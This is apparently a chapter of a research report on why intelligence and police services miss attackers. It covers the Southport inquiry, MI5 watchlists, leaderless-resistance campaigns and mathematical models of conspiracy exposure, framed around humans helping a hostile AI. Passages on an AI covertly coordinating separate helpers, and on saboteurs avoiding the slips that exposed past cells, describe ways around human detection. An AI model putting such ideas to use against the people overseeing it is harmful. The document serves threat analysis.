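Schools referred him to Prevent in December 2019 and twice in 2021, partly because of his interest in school shootings and past terrorist attacks. Each time, counterterrorism officers closed the case without sending it to one of the program's local "Channel" panels. A review commissioned by the police and the Home Office, and announced in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack* (2025), found that the officers had put too much weight on the absence of a clear ideology.

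On 17 March 2022 the police found Rudakubana on a bus with a knife and did not arrest him. Sir Adrian Fulford, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, published his first-phase findings on 13 April 2026. According to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*, he concluded that the officers would have arrested Rudakubana if they had taken the earlier incidents into account, and would then have found an al-Qaeda manual and seeds for making the poison ricin. The police accepted that they had missed an opportunity. Police Professional's *'Fundamental failure' by police and agencies to assess risk* quotes Fulford on a "disturbing lack of clarity" about which agency was in charge. For example, the local police team assumed in 2019 that Prevent would take the lead once it had the referral.

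He also blamed the parents, who knew far more than any official. A week before the attack, Rudakubana's father stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school but, like the relatives of many plotters, did not call the police.

Fulford reached a stronger conclusion than Saunders or the Norwegian commission. Newswav's *Southport killer's parents 'bear considerable blame' for 'preventable' attack, damning report finds* quotes him as saying that the attack "could have been and it should have been prevented". IBTimes UK's *Southport Inquiry Finds the Murders of Three Girls 'Foreseeable and Avoidable'* reports his finding that "some form of grave violence" was foreseeable. He did not claim that anyone could have predicted an attack on a dance class, which would have been much harder to foresee.

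The number of missed chances also makes a firm verdict easier. Suppose that officials and parents had five separate chances to stop Rudakubana, and that each would have worked 40% of the time. No single agency could then say that its own action would probably have prevented the murders, but the probability that at least one of the five would have done so is

$$1-0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

The formula assumes that the chances were independent, but they were not fully independent, because several agencies made the same mistake of leaving the case to someone else. The figures are invented, but they show why Saunders had to be more cautious, since he had only a couple of missed chances to consider in MI5's handling of Abedi.

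The officers who closed the referrals were right in one sense, because Prevent exists to deal with terrorism and the police never established that Rudakubana had a terrorist motive. If he had told his teachers that he supported Islamic State, he might well have gone to a Channel panel, though he would have been no more dangerous. But treating every violent or disturbed teenager as a possible terrorist would produce a large number of cases. Prevent received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, and staff could identify no ideology in 56% of them, or nearly 5,000. Someone who wanted to help a hostile AI could be missed in the same way, at least until an agency had the job of looking for such people.

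Fulford made 67 recommendations. In the UK Government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, the home secretary promised a response that summer and listed changes the government had already made, including a new assessment framework for Prevent. The inquiry's second phase, on people fixated with violence, opened on 8 September 2026 with two weeks of seminar-style hearings (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). It has also heard evidence on attackers' use of AI chatbots, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. In October local councils asked for guidance so that their staff would not have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). The hearings have not settled who should decide instead.

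Police can also hold evidence of terrorism without knowing it. Greater Manchester Police arrested Jihad Al-Shamie in February 2025 over allegations unrelated to terrorism and seized his phone. It contained signs of his extremism, but nobody analysed it until after he attacked a Manchester synagogue that October. *Home Secretary announces public inquiry into Manchester Synagogue terror attack deaths* (Henrys, 2026) reports that the chief constable has apologized for missed opportunities and that a public inquiry will examine the case. The inquiry will have to ask how often police seize phones when investigating other crimes, and how long they take to analyse them.

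### How many attackers were already known

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the journalist Ryan Gallagher reviewed ten high-profile jihadist attacks in Western countries since 2013 for the news site The Intercept. In all ten, the authorities already knew of at least one attacker. But he chose famous attacks, and counting by attack overstates the share of attackers who were known. If the authorities know of half of all attackers, and each attacker's chance of being known is independent, the probability that they know of at least one member of a group of three is $1-0.5^3$, or about 88%.

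Another sample consists of the ten best-known attacks in Britain between March 2017 and the end of 2021. This sample is selective too. It leaves out, for example, the car attack outside Parliament in August 2018 and the stabbings at Manchester Victoria station that December. Inquests, official reviews and press reports show how the authorities had dealt with each of the 12 attackers.

| Position when he attacked | Attackers | Number |
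|---|---|---|
| Open case with MI5, the police or Prevent | Khuram Butt (London Bridge), Ahmed Hassan (Parsons Green), Usman Khan (Fishmongers' Hall), Sudesh Amman (Streatham) | 4 |
| Officials had looked at him and moved on | Khalid Masood (Westminster), Salman Abedi (Manchester Arena), Khairi Saadallah (Reading), Ali Harbi Ali (murder of David Amess) | 4 |
| No known counterterrorism record in Britain | Rachid Redouane and Youssef Zaghba (London Bridge), Darren Osborne (Finsbury Park), Emad al-Swealmeen (Liverpool) | 4 |

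Eight of the 12 men were known in some way, and eight of the ten attacks involved at least one of them. But "known" covers very different levels of attention. MI5 had briefly received information about Saadallah in 2019. Amman had just left prison after a terrorism sentence, and armed officers were following him on foot, only yards away. He still stabbed two people before they shot him dead, about a minute after he started to attack.

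Zaghba had no British record but was known to the Italian authorities, so even his place in the table depends on which country's files you search.

### Ranking subjects of interest

In 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 open subjects of interest and more than 20,000 closed ones. Three of the six attackers that spring were on these lists, but they made up only about one in 7,700 of the people listed.

MI5's lists were still useful. The other three attackers had never been on a list, and the country had 66 million people, so the rate among people who had never been listed was about one in 22 million. Someone on a list was therefore almost 2,900 times as likely to attack as someone who wasn't. A service should use information that good, but it still could not arrest or follow everyone on the lists.

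The closed files are the harder problem. One of the 3,000 people under open investigation attacked that spring, compared with two of the 20,000 whose files had been closed. People under open investigation were therefore about three times as likely to attack, but the closed files included more of the attackers. With so few attackers, these ratios could easily change in another year. Still, a service that concentrates on its highest-risk subjects, as it should, will sometimes miss an attack by one of the many people it considers low-risk.

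Anderson reports that before the Manchester bombing, MI5 ran a data exercise to search its closed files for people who might have become active again. The exercise identified Abedi as one of a small number who deserved another look. MI5 had scheduled a meeting on the results for 31 May 2017, nine days after he carried out the bombing.

Such a ranking can help officers decide whose files to recheck, but following everyone near the top would take too many people. Suppose that MI5 ranked its 20,000 closed files well enough to put half of future attackers in the top 1%. In a year with two attackers from this group, the top 200 names would include one of them. If following one person around the clock takes 20 officers, following all 200 would take 4,000, about as many people as MI5 then employed. If an officer spent two days rechecking each file, all 200 would take 400 working days, or about two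 people for a year. But a recheck helps only if it turns up something new about the future attacker, and someone preparing a knife attack may leave no evidence to find.

Giving the police more names doesn't necessarily help. Alexander Rawle, a YouTube executive, told the Southport inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister asked whether he was seriously suggesting that the police would not want the information. Both concerns are reasonable, as with the extra referrals to Prevent.

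### Reading the file with the ending known

ASIO warned the Australian Senate about "the handicaps of hindsight", meaning that what looks obvious after an attack may not have looked obvious at the time. The warning is self-interested but sound. Inquiries have the same weakness as studies that begin with known terrorists, because the judge reads one file out of thousands, knowing that the person attacked.

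Inquiries also have many possible mistakes to choose from. If each of ten agencies handles a typical case imperfectly, an investigator with enough time will find ten failings behind any attack, and also behind most cases in which nothing happened. This objection applies less to Fulford's strongest evidence. A boy with a record of violence who was out with a knife should have alarmed any officer who had seen his history, regardless of what happened two years later.

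A fairer test would mix an attacker's file, as it stood a month before the attack, with 99 similar files and ask experienced officers to pick the most dangerous person. Inquiries do not seem to do this. The closest equivalent is MI5's data exercise, which selected Abedi before anyone knew what he would do. The exercise is better evidence that MI5 could have singled him out than anything written after the bombing, but it doesn't show that holding the 31 May meeting a month earlier would have led MI5 to act in time.

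Hindsight can also bias an account in the service's favour. Saunders learned only by questioning officers that MI5's official account made its decisions look more settled than they had been. An agency that reviews its own file after an attack has reasons to remember the information as ambiguous. ASIO's reviewer came from outside the agency, but the review remains secret, so the public has to rely on Bell to check it.

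People also disagree about what counts as a failure. HeadTopics' *Mike Burgess Defends ASIO Leadership Amid Bondi Attack Backlash* contrasts Burgess with Dennis Richardson, who ran ASIO when bombers killed 202 people in Bali in 2002. Richardson told a parliamentary inquiry that every act of terrorism represents an intelligence failure. Burgess wrote that not knowing about the Bondi plot did not necessarily mean that ASIO had failed or that his officers had made mistakes. Both could be right about the same attack, because Richardson was judging a service by the result and Burgess by its decisions.

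In August 2024 ASIO had raised the national threat level to "probable". It warned that the most likely attack would involve one person or a small group using easily obtained weapons such as guns, with little or no notice. The Bondi attack 16 months later fit this description well, though Burgess acknowledged to the commission that when ASIO gave the warning, it had not assessed Jewish Australians as the most likely target. ASIO also had a file on one of the accused but never connected it with the warning. To do so, it would have needed a reason to pick his file over all the others.

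## Campaigns without leaders and cells that lasted for years

Most of the attackers in those inquiries struck once and were dead or under arrest within hours. A few people have attacked repeatedly for years before anyone identified them. Some of them kept to themselves, but extremists have also made a doctrine of working without leaders or links to one another.

### Beam's argument

The best-known argument for leaderless resistance comes from Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas. According to SPLC's *Louis Beam*, a profile by a civil rights group that tracks extremists, an all-white jury acquitted him of sedition in 1988. He then founded a racist magazine, where he published *Leaderless Resistance* (Beam, 1992), an essay he had written in 1983. In it, he credits the idea to Ulius Louis Amoss, an intelligence officer who proposed it in 1962 as a defence against a communist takeover.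 *'Leaderless Resistance'*, an article on the concept's origins, traces the method to a neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s, the National Socialist Liberation Front, but credits Beam with the first comprehensive definition.

Beam was worried about infiltration. Most organizations are pyramids, in which orders come down from a leader, and an informant can expose everyone below him and often people above him. Communists had reduced this danger by dividing members into cells that knew nothing of one another. Beam thought his own movement couldn't copy them, because such cells need a headquarters, money and outside support. He proposed "phantom cells", many of them a single person, with no headquarters. People with the same outlook would follow the same news and react in similar ways without orders. Police who infiltrated one cell would learn nothing about the others.

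Beam's main historical example fits leaderless resistance badly. The committees of correspondence, which organized resistance to Britain before the American Revolution, existed to write to one another, and Beam describes how information passed between them. They also had wide public support, and in the war that followed the Americans had an army, a congress and a French alliance.

The strategy protects a cell by cutting it off from any larger organization, so the cell also loses what an organization provides. Beam leaves members to acquire the necessary skills themselves. They must also find their own weapons, which is why a would-be gunman may end up asking an undercover officer for them. No leader can time one attack to support another, forbid an attack that would disgust the movement's own supporters, or call a ceasefire, as the leaders of the Irish Republican Army did in 1994 and 1997.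 An AI that instructed helpers separately might give them training and coordination without any of them knowing the others, a combination that Beam thought his movement could not achieve.

### Five campaigns

The table compares five campaigns that people often cite as examples of long survival. They are famous because they lasted, and the table leaves out everyone the police caught after a first attack, so it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

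| Campaign | Years of attacks | People | Attacks | Deaths | First attack to identification | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, Greece | 1975–2002 | 19 charged | 23 murders, many bombings and robberies | 23 | Over 26 years | A bomb that went off early |
| Ted Kaczynski, United States | 1978–1995 | 1 | 16 bombs | 3 | Nearly 18 years | His brother |
| National Socialist Underground, Germany | 1999–2011 | 3, with helpers | 10 murders, 3 bombings, 15 robberies | 10 | 12 years | A bank robbery |
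| "The Family", United States | 1996–2001 | At least 16 | About 20 arsons and other sabotage | 0 | About 8 years | A member who recorded the others |
| Eric Rudolph, United States | 1996–1998 | 1 | 4 bombings | 2 | 18 months | A witness who noted his licence plate |

Kaczynski was a mathematician who had taught at Berkeley and lived in a cabin in Montana. His bombs went mostly to people connected with universities, airlines and technology. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) describes a task force that grew to more than 150 full-time staff, who examined the remains of every bomb and studied the victims' lives in detail. This work did little to identify him, because he used common materials and picked strangers as victims. Investigators correctly inferred that he had grown up in Chicago and later lived around Salt Lake City and San Francisco, but their guesses about his job ranged from aircraft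 mechanic to scientist.

In 1995 Kaczynski sent the authorities a 35,000-word essay on the ills of modern society. The FBI's director and the attorney general approved its publication in the hope that a reader would recognize the author. His brother David was among the thousands of people who suggested suspects, and he also supplied letters that Kaczynski had written. FBI linguists concluded that the same man had almost certainly written the letters and the essay. Kaczynski had told nobody about the bombs, so David could report only his ideas, his style and where he had lived, but that was enough once the police could compare it with the essay.

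Rudolph bombed the Olympic park in Atlanta in July 1996, then an abortion clinic and a gay nightclub in the same area, and finally a clinic in Birmingham, Alabama. He killed two people and injured more than 150 (Department of Justice, *Eric Robert Rudolph to Plead Guilty to Serial Bombing Attacks in Atlanta*, 2005). Early suspects included Richard Jewell, a security guard at the park, whom investigators later cleared (Unsolved Mysteries, *Eric Rudolph*). An FBI official said at the prosecutors' news conference that investigators had worked through more than 27,000 initial leads (CNN, *US Attorney in Eric Rudolph Case Explains Deal*, 2005). Nothing connected Rudolph with any of the bombings until a young man in Birmingham followed him from the scene and took down his pickup's license plate number.

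Officers reached Rudolph's home too late and found an open door and oatmeal on the table (Deseret News' *Rudolph will plead guilty to bombings*). He hid in the mountains of North Carolina for five years, until a rookie policeman caught him searching a bin behind a grocery store at 3:30 one morning (ABA Journal's *April 13, 2005*). The prosecutor David Nahmias said the bombings ended only because Rudolph was on the run. There is good evidence for this, since Rudolph admitted to planning another attack after he fled, and agents dug up a finished bomb and more than 250 pounds of dynamite. Identifying him was enough to stop the bombings, years before police caught him.

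### A cell that one member exposed

As in Beam's model, the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had no leaders or membership list, and anyone who damaged property to protect the environment could claim to act for it. But the people behind some of its best-known American fires formed an ordinary conspiracy. The Department of Justice's *Pacific Northwest Environmental Extremist and Arsonist Pleads Guilty* describes at least 16 people, known as the Family, who met to plan attacks, used code names and divided the work. It links them to more than 40 criminal acts and over $45 million in damage.

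For years the police could not charge anyone. Arson burns most of its own evidence, as Thad Buchanan, a retired police captain from Eugene, Oregon, explains in The Seattle Times' *An activist-turned-informant* (2006). The break came from gossip after arsonists burned 35 vehicles at a Eugene car dealership in March 2001. Shortly afterwards a woman reported her vehicle missing, apparently believing that a local guitarist named Jake Ferguson had taken it, and then withdrew the report. A few days later another woman came to the police station and asked about both the vehicle and the fire.

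The police had never heard of Ferguson. They searched the truck and found nothing to connect him with the fire, but he remained a suspect, and a grand jury later questioned several of his friends. In 2004 the FBI merged seven investigations into one, Operation Backfire, according to EBSCO. By that September Ferguson was cooperating. He travelled the country with a hidden recorder and got at least six alleged accomplices to talk about old attacks. Yet several defence lawyers say they saw no evidence that he had taken part in the dealership fire. If he had no part in it, the police uncovered the Family by suspecting one of its members of a crime he had not committed.

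The arrests began in December 2005, four years after the last fires. The members had promised to take their secrets to the grave, but many named others and made deals with prosecutors, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Playing with Fire*. *Ten ELF/ALF Activists Sentenced*, an article in the activist magazine Fifth Estate, reports that six of the ten people sentenced in Oregon cooperated, while the other four admitted their own guilt but refused to incriminate anyone else. One defendant, Chelsea Gerlach, made a deal and then persuaded her boyfriend and others to plead guilty (HeraldNet's *Environmentalist gets 9 years for arsons*). Ferguson told The Seattle Times, "I didn't roll; people rolled on me," denying that he had betrayed the group first.

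Beam had warned about chains of betrayal like this one. Ferguson could expose the others because he had travelled and scouted targets with them. If each member had worked alone, Ferguson's recordings would have been useless, but the fires that needed several people, a shared workshop and a lookout would have been much harder to set.

### Two groups in Europe

November 17, a Marxist group in Athens, began in December 1975 by murdering the local CIA station chief. *Greek Domestic Terrorism*, a summary from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says the group killed at least 23 people, including four Americans. The Greek authorities arrested none of its members for 27 years.

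The state was partly at fault. Papageorgiou (2020), in *Dismantling of 17 November*, quotes a security specialist who believes that governments of both left and right thought it safer to keep the secret services divided and inefficient than to make them powerful. When November 17 carried out no attacks between October 1981 and November 1983, the police, intelligence services and press presumed that it had dissolved. The official view in 1982 was that it might be a "phantom organization", in reality only a few isolated anarchists who believed in armed struggle. This mistaken description resembles Beam's ideal.

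In June 2000 the group shot dead Brigadier Stephen Saunders, the British defence attaché. The murder put heavy pressure on the Greek government, which was preparing to host the 2004 Olympics. The government passed a new anti-terrorism law that offered leniency to members who cooperated, and worked more closely with British and American services. On 29 June 2002 a bomb blew up in the hand of Savvas Xiros, an icon painter, at the port of Piraeus. The Christian Science Monitor's *How 'November 17' was foiled* reports that a pistol found beside him was one the group had stolen from a police officer in 1984 and used in later murders. The police soon found two hideouts full of weapons and arrested 19 suspects.

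Papageorgiou credits the reforms, and the Greek minister in charge of the police called the new techniques essential. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the American military academy, attributes the group's end to its own massive blunder. Both accounts can be partly right, because the accident produced the first name and officers who had reorganized their old files could do more with it. But the reforms had been under way for more than a year without an arrest, so they can't explain why the break in the case came on that day.

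The National Socialist Underground (NSU) was a German neo-Nazi cell. Its core members, Uwe Mundlos, Uwe Böhnhardt and Beate Zschäpe, went into hiding in 1998 after police found pipe bombs in a garage they used in Jena. Between 2000 and 2007 the group murdered nine men from immigrant families and a policewoman. It also set off three bombs and committed 15 robberies.

The German police knew the three fugitives' names, and ballistic tests showed that one pistol had killed all nine men. But they looked for the killer mainly in Turkish organized crime and treated some of the victims' relatives as suspects. The intelligence services paid informants in the neo-Nazi scene that the three came from, but nobody connected the fugitives with the murders. In November 2011 police closed in on a camper van after a bank robbery in Eisenach and found Mundlos and Böhnhardt dead inside. Zschäpe set fire to their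 flat, sent out videos in which the group claimed the murders, and gave herself up. In 2018 a court sentenced her to life in prison and convicted four men who had supported the group.

### What kept them hidden

Group size explains less than Beam's argument suggests. November 17 had perhaps 15 or more members and lasted the longest, while Rudolph worked alone and lasted 18 months. How members are tied to each other may matter more than how many there are. Three of the accused in the November 17 case were brothers, and insiders quoted in Dawn's *After 27 years of secrecy Greek terrorist cell is exposed* thought this was why the group was so hard to penetrate. That would fit the American data, in which plotters with more connections did better but those who tried to recruit others did much worse. Family ties don't always protect an attacker, though. Kaczynski was caught after his brother reported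 his suspicions to the FBI.

Long pauses helped some of them avoid capture. Kaczynski averaged less than one bomb a year, and after a witness saw him in 1987 he stopped for six years. November 17's pause in the early 1980s persuaded officials that the group was gone. But Rudolph set off three bombs in seven months and was still unknown to the police a year later. The Family stopped setting fires in 2001, but that did not protect its members, because investigators went back to the old cases and by then could get someone to talk.

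Outside support ranged from almost none to a good deal. Kaczynski's relatives sent him money without knowing about the bombs. Supporters supplied the NSU with flats, identity papers and a gun. Many Greeks on the left saw November 17 as a kind of Robin Hood, which may have discouraged tips. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Eric Rudolph hiding in plain sight*, a small band of sympathizers probably helped Rudolph, many residents had seen him without thinking of the FBI's posters, and many police believed he had left the area. Eugene Weekly's *Burning Activism* (2026) describes Eugene as the centre of American environmental protest in the 1990s. The Family's views did not stand out there because many people around them shared those views but never burned anything.

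Wrong assumptions delayed the Greek investigation and did the most harm in Germany, where officers could have looked among known neo-Nazis years earlier. But the ELF claimed many of its fires, so investigators knew from the start which movement was responsible and still had no names for years. Any long investigation also looks full of mistaken theories afterwards, because most theories in an unsolved case are wrong.

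### What gave them away

Forensic work mostly linked crimes to each other and did not produce the first suspect in any of the five cases. The German police knew that one pistol had killed nine people, and the FBI knew that one man had built a series of bombs, but those links did not identify the culprits. Forensic evidence became powerful once somebody had named a suspect. Linguistic analysis supported a warrant to search Kaczynski's cabin, and the pistol at Piraeus tied Xiros to crimes going back 18 years.

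The names came instead from a relative, a bystander, gossip about a truck, an accident and a robbery. Each attack was another chance for such a slip. Isolation protected the NSU, but it also left the group with no organization to pay its bills. It had to rob banks, a risk that had nothing to do with its cause. Kaczynski took his greatest risk because he wanted people to read his essay, and its publication got him caught. A saboteur who needed neither money nor an audience would avoid both risks.

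### Terrorgram

Beam expected newspapers, leaflets and computers to coordinate his phantom cells. The Terrorgram Collective, a network of channels on the messaging app Telegram, tried to do this. It urged white supremacists to commit murder and sabotage, published instructions and lists of targets, and celebrated past attackers as saints. In October 2022, a 19-year-old who had credited Terrorgram in his manifesto shot and killed two people outside an LGBT bar in Bratislava.

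In September 2024 American prosecutors charged Dallas Humber of California and Matthew Allison of Idaho with leading the network. The charges included soliciting hate crimes and soliciting the murder of federal officials. The indictment described a stabbing near a mosque in Turkey and a plot against New Jersey electricity facilities whose alleged planner had confided in an undercover officer. Britain had already banned the network that April, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organization in January 2025. Humber pleaded guilty and received a 30-year sentence.

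Terrorgram's attackers did not have to know one another, so arresting one would not expose the rest. But the people who wrote and distributed the propaganda had to reach strangers, which made them easier to find than the attackers. Journalists published Humber's name in 2023, more than a year before her arrest. A network that depends on a few publishers has leaders in practice, and prosecutors can charge them. Even after the publishers are in prison, anyone who has read the material can still attack, and the police may have no record of him.

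It is unclear whether such arrests reduce attacks. VOX-Pol's *Unpacking the Role of Leadership in Decentralized Extremist Networks* predicts that trials of prominent white supremacists will produce useful evidence on how much leaders matter. It also cites Graham Macklin, who studies the far right and argues that the importance of lone attackers complicates the idea of a network. Researchers might count a teenager who reads a channel and then shoots someone as a member, a follower or only a reader, and their choice affects how many attacks they attribute to the group.

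### Does the strategy defeat the police?

Beam thought that a thousand small cells would be an "intelligence nightmare" for the government. Much of the counterterrorism literature also treats protection from detection as the main purpose of leaderless resistance. Joosse (2014) disputes this in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*. In earlier work on the ELF, he had argued that the lack of an organization let people with quite different beliefs act under one name without settling their disagreements. *Loneliness of Lone Wolves* treats leaderless resistance as rhetoric that raises the morale of both its advocates and would-be attackers. A leader whose group has collapsed can tell himself that thousands of unseen allies are about to act.

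Sweeney (2019), in *Leaderless Resistance and the Truly Leaderless*, finds the literature conceptually unclear. It commonly treats leaderless resistance both as a tactic that an organization uses to shield its leaders and members from prosecution and as a product of organizational failure, adopted because the police have already beaten the movement. The ELF illustrates the confusion. Members of the Family worked together, so strictly speaking the group is not evidence for the success or failure of leaderless resistance, yet a writer can cite it as a success because it lasted or as a failure because Ferguson brought it down.

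The political results support critics who say that the strategy survives only by achieving little. November 17 did not drive American forces out of Greece or bring about a revolution. Kaczynski did not turn people against technology, and Rudolph did not end abortion. The Family had more success with its immediate aims. It destroyed a slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, in 1997, and the plant never reopened. In the American plot data, property crimes reach their immediate goal far more often than plots to kill.

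The number of deaths partly supports the same conclusion. The five campaigns killed 38 people over a combined total of about 60 years. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 with one bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, and a state trooper arrested him about 90 minutes later because his car had no licence plate. Researchers disagree about whether his attack counts as leaderless resistance. A friend helped him, but nobody seems to have directed him. People who stay free for years have tended to kill few at a time, but an attacker doesn't need to stay free for long to kill many people. A single successful act of sabotage by helpers of a hostile AI might matter more than a long campaign, so the poor political record of these groups offers only limited reassurance.

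Their survival also says little about how good the strategy is. Suppose that 1,000 groups begin campaigns, all equally careful, and that each attack gives the police a 30% chance of identifying the group. After ten attacks, the number still unknown to the police is

$$1000 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 28.$$

Those 28 would have had the same habits as the 972 whom the police had caught, so a historian who studied only the 28 could mistake habits such as long pauses or a refusal to recruit strangers for the cause of their success. To learn whether pauses or family ties help, researchers would have to compare long campaigns with similar ones that ended quickly, and the five cases don't allow that comparison.

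These cases do not show that the police always win in the end. The Christian Science Monitor's *FBI usually does get its man, even if tardily* says that just about all such criminals get caught eventually, but its examples are people who were caught. One member of the Family, Josephine Overaker, was still missing in 2022, more than 20 years after the last fires. Greece's other long-lived left-wing group, Revolutionary Popular Struggle, stopped its attacks in 1995, but the police identified and arrested its members only after the November 17 arrests gave them new information. Without the accident at Piraeus, the police might still not know who those people were.

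Some attackers have never been identified. In April 2013 somebody fired rifles at an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and caused more than $15 million in damage. A decade later the authorities had charged nobody, and they had not established publicly whether a cell, a lone gunman or someone with inside knowledge of the site was responsible.

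## Mathematical models of secrecy and search

The calculation of how many campaigns survive ten attacks used an invented 30% chance that each attack would expose the group. Several researchers have tried to estimate such chances. Their models are simple and some of the estimates rest on very little evidence, but writing a formula requires them to state their assumptions.

### The size of the group

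Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance, $q$, of giving the plot away, and that one member's slip has nothing to do with another's. The plot stays secret only if none of the $n$ members slips, so the chance of exposure is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the formula gives 10% for a lone plotter, 41% for a group of five and 65% for a group of ten. If $q$ is instead each plot's chance of success, the same formula gives the chance that at least one of $n$ separate plots succeeds.

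In *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (2016), Gordon Woo of RMS, a firm that models disasters for insurers, estimates the chance that American or British surveillance will stop a plot at 26% for one person, 46% for two, 60% for three, 78% for five and 95% for ten. Setting $q$ to 0.26 in the formula reproduces all these figures to within a percentage point. The estimates cover only electronic surveillance and contact chaining, which means tracing calls and messages outward from known suspects. Woo expects tips, informants and stings to stop more plots. Terrorists apparently reason in a similar way. Woo quotes a message in which Osama bin Laden advised using no more than ten men for a large operation against the United States.

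Woo's figures come from his firm's analysis of terrorist networks, apparently not from a count of plots and their outcomes. *The larger the terrorist cells, the easier to foil the plot* (Canadian Underwriter, 2010) describes a talk in which he assumed that each plotter has three to ten outside contacts. A lone plotter's 26% chance of exposure then works out at about 10% per contact with three contacts, or 3% with ten. The talk gave the same percentages for one, five and ten people as the 2016 paper, although Snowden's disclosures came between the two. Woo writes that after the disclosures terrorists used more encryption and new laws curbed surveillance. If the figures measured how well surveillance worked, they should have changed.

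They are also hard to reconcile with the American record, in which surveillance seldom supplied the first lead. Surveillance can help later, but if it caught a quarter of lone plotters and most groups, it should appear in that record more often.

The assumption that slips are independent is also a problem. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Woo points out that close relatives who plot together need to exchange very few messages. One neighbour had noticed odd activity in the couple's garage late at night but didn't report it for fear of seeming to profile them. Her call would have exposed them both, so in this respect two plotters were hardly easier to catch than one. If husband and wife share all their risks, the formula should treat them as one person, with a 26% chance of exposure instead of 46%.

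With $q$ at 0.26, surveillance should stop a five-person group three times as often as a lone plotter, but the recorded advantage of lone actors is small or disputed. A likely reason is that $q$ differs between people. A lone plotter has to do all the buying, driving and scouting that a group can divide up.

Another model fits the record better. Suppose that a plot needs a fixed number of risky steps, such as ordering a chemical or asking someone for a gun, and that each has a 3% chance of alerting the police. A bomb plot with 20 such steps has a chance of exposure of

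$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 46\%,$$

and a knife attack with two steps has a chance of 6%. The number of plotters does not appear in the calculation. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result resembles the gap that Ellis and colleagues found between explosives plots and knife plots in Europe.

### Leaks over time

A group that keeps a secret for a month may not keep it for ten years. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, added time to the calculation in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to know whether thousands of people could hide a faked Moon landing or a cure for cancer. He gave each conspirator the same small chance, $p$, of leaking the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and assumed that one leak would end the conspiracy. For $N$ conspirators and $t$ years, the chance of exposure is

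$$L=1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}.$$

To estimate $p$, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and counted everyone who might have been involved. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
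| Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate to favor the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, and 125 people could keep one for a century.

A terrorist cell is far smaller. Ten people would have one chance in 24,000 of leaking their secret within a year at the lowest rate, and one in 400 at the highest. Woo gives the same ten people a 95% chance of being caught. The two estimates measure different things, because Grimes counts only leaks from inside and leaves out anyone looking for the conspirators. His $p$ is also much too low if few of the people he counted knew the secret. The 30,000 in the first row is the NSA's whole staff, and if only 300 of them had known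 about the program, $p$ would be 100 times higher.

Readers found a mathematical mistake within three days. Grimes's curves for conspiracies whose members gradually die showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, pointed out that this is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes accepted the point. The mistake did not affect his main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a corrected formula. Another commenter objected that nobody can derive a general value of $p$ from three cases when one value is more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

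Both versions of the formula allow at most one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know the secret, because $1-(1-p)^N$ can never exceed one. For very large groups, the result therefore depends on the unit, which Grimes set at a year in 2016 and a week in 2021. For the 886,640 employees of a list of drug companies, his 2021 paper gives a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks. With the same yearly $p$, the 2016 formula gives about 160 weeks. For a cell of ten, the choice of unit makes no practical difference.

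In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects to the whole approach because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Undiscovered plots can't be counted either. He also draws on an argument that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. This applies to terrorism too, since a man planning a knife attack needs secrecy for a few days and may not mind who learns of his plan afterwards.

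A model with a fixed $p$ also leaves out the conspirators' reasons for talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when a member would lose little and gain much by defecting. Governments can influence both, as Greece did by offering leniency to members of November 17 who cooperated, and as American prosecutors did by making deals with members of the Family.

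### Who talks to whom

Members of a group need to communicate to coordinate an attack, and the police might notice any exchange. Suppose each pair of members in regular contact has a 2% chance of exposing the group. If ten people are all in contact with one another, they have 45 links and a 60% chance of exposure. If nine of them deal only with the tenth, they have nine links and a 17% chance, but every message has to go through the tenth, who could name everybody if arrested.

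The Dutch researchers Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers modelled the design of a clandestine network as a bargain between secrecy and efficiency and looked for the structure that best balances the two. If every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best structure either connects everyone through one central person or has everyone talk to everyone, depending on how likely the police are to notice a link. If central people are more exposed, the best structure looks more like loosely joined cells. The criminologist Carlo Morselli and his colleagues argued that the balance depends on time, because drug traffickers want to be paid soon and accept the risk of frequent contact, while terrorists can wait. In a model by the economists Walter Enders and Xuejuan Su, terrorists respond to more infiltration by communicating less, which affects how complex their attacks can be.

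If that is right, infiltration can help police even when it produces no arrests, because it pushes plotters towards simpler attacks. But simpler attacks are harder to stop, so infiltration would reduce the deaths per attack but perhaps not the number of attacks.

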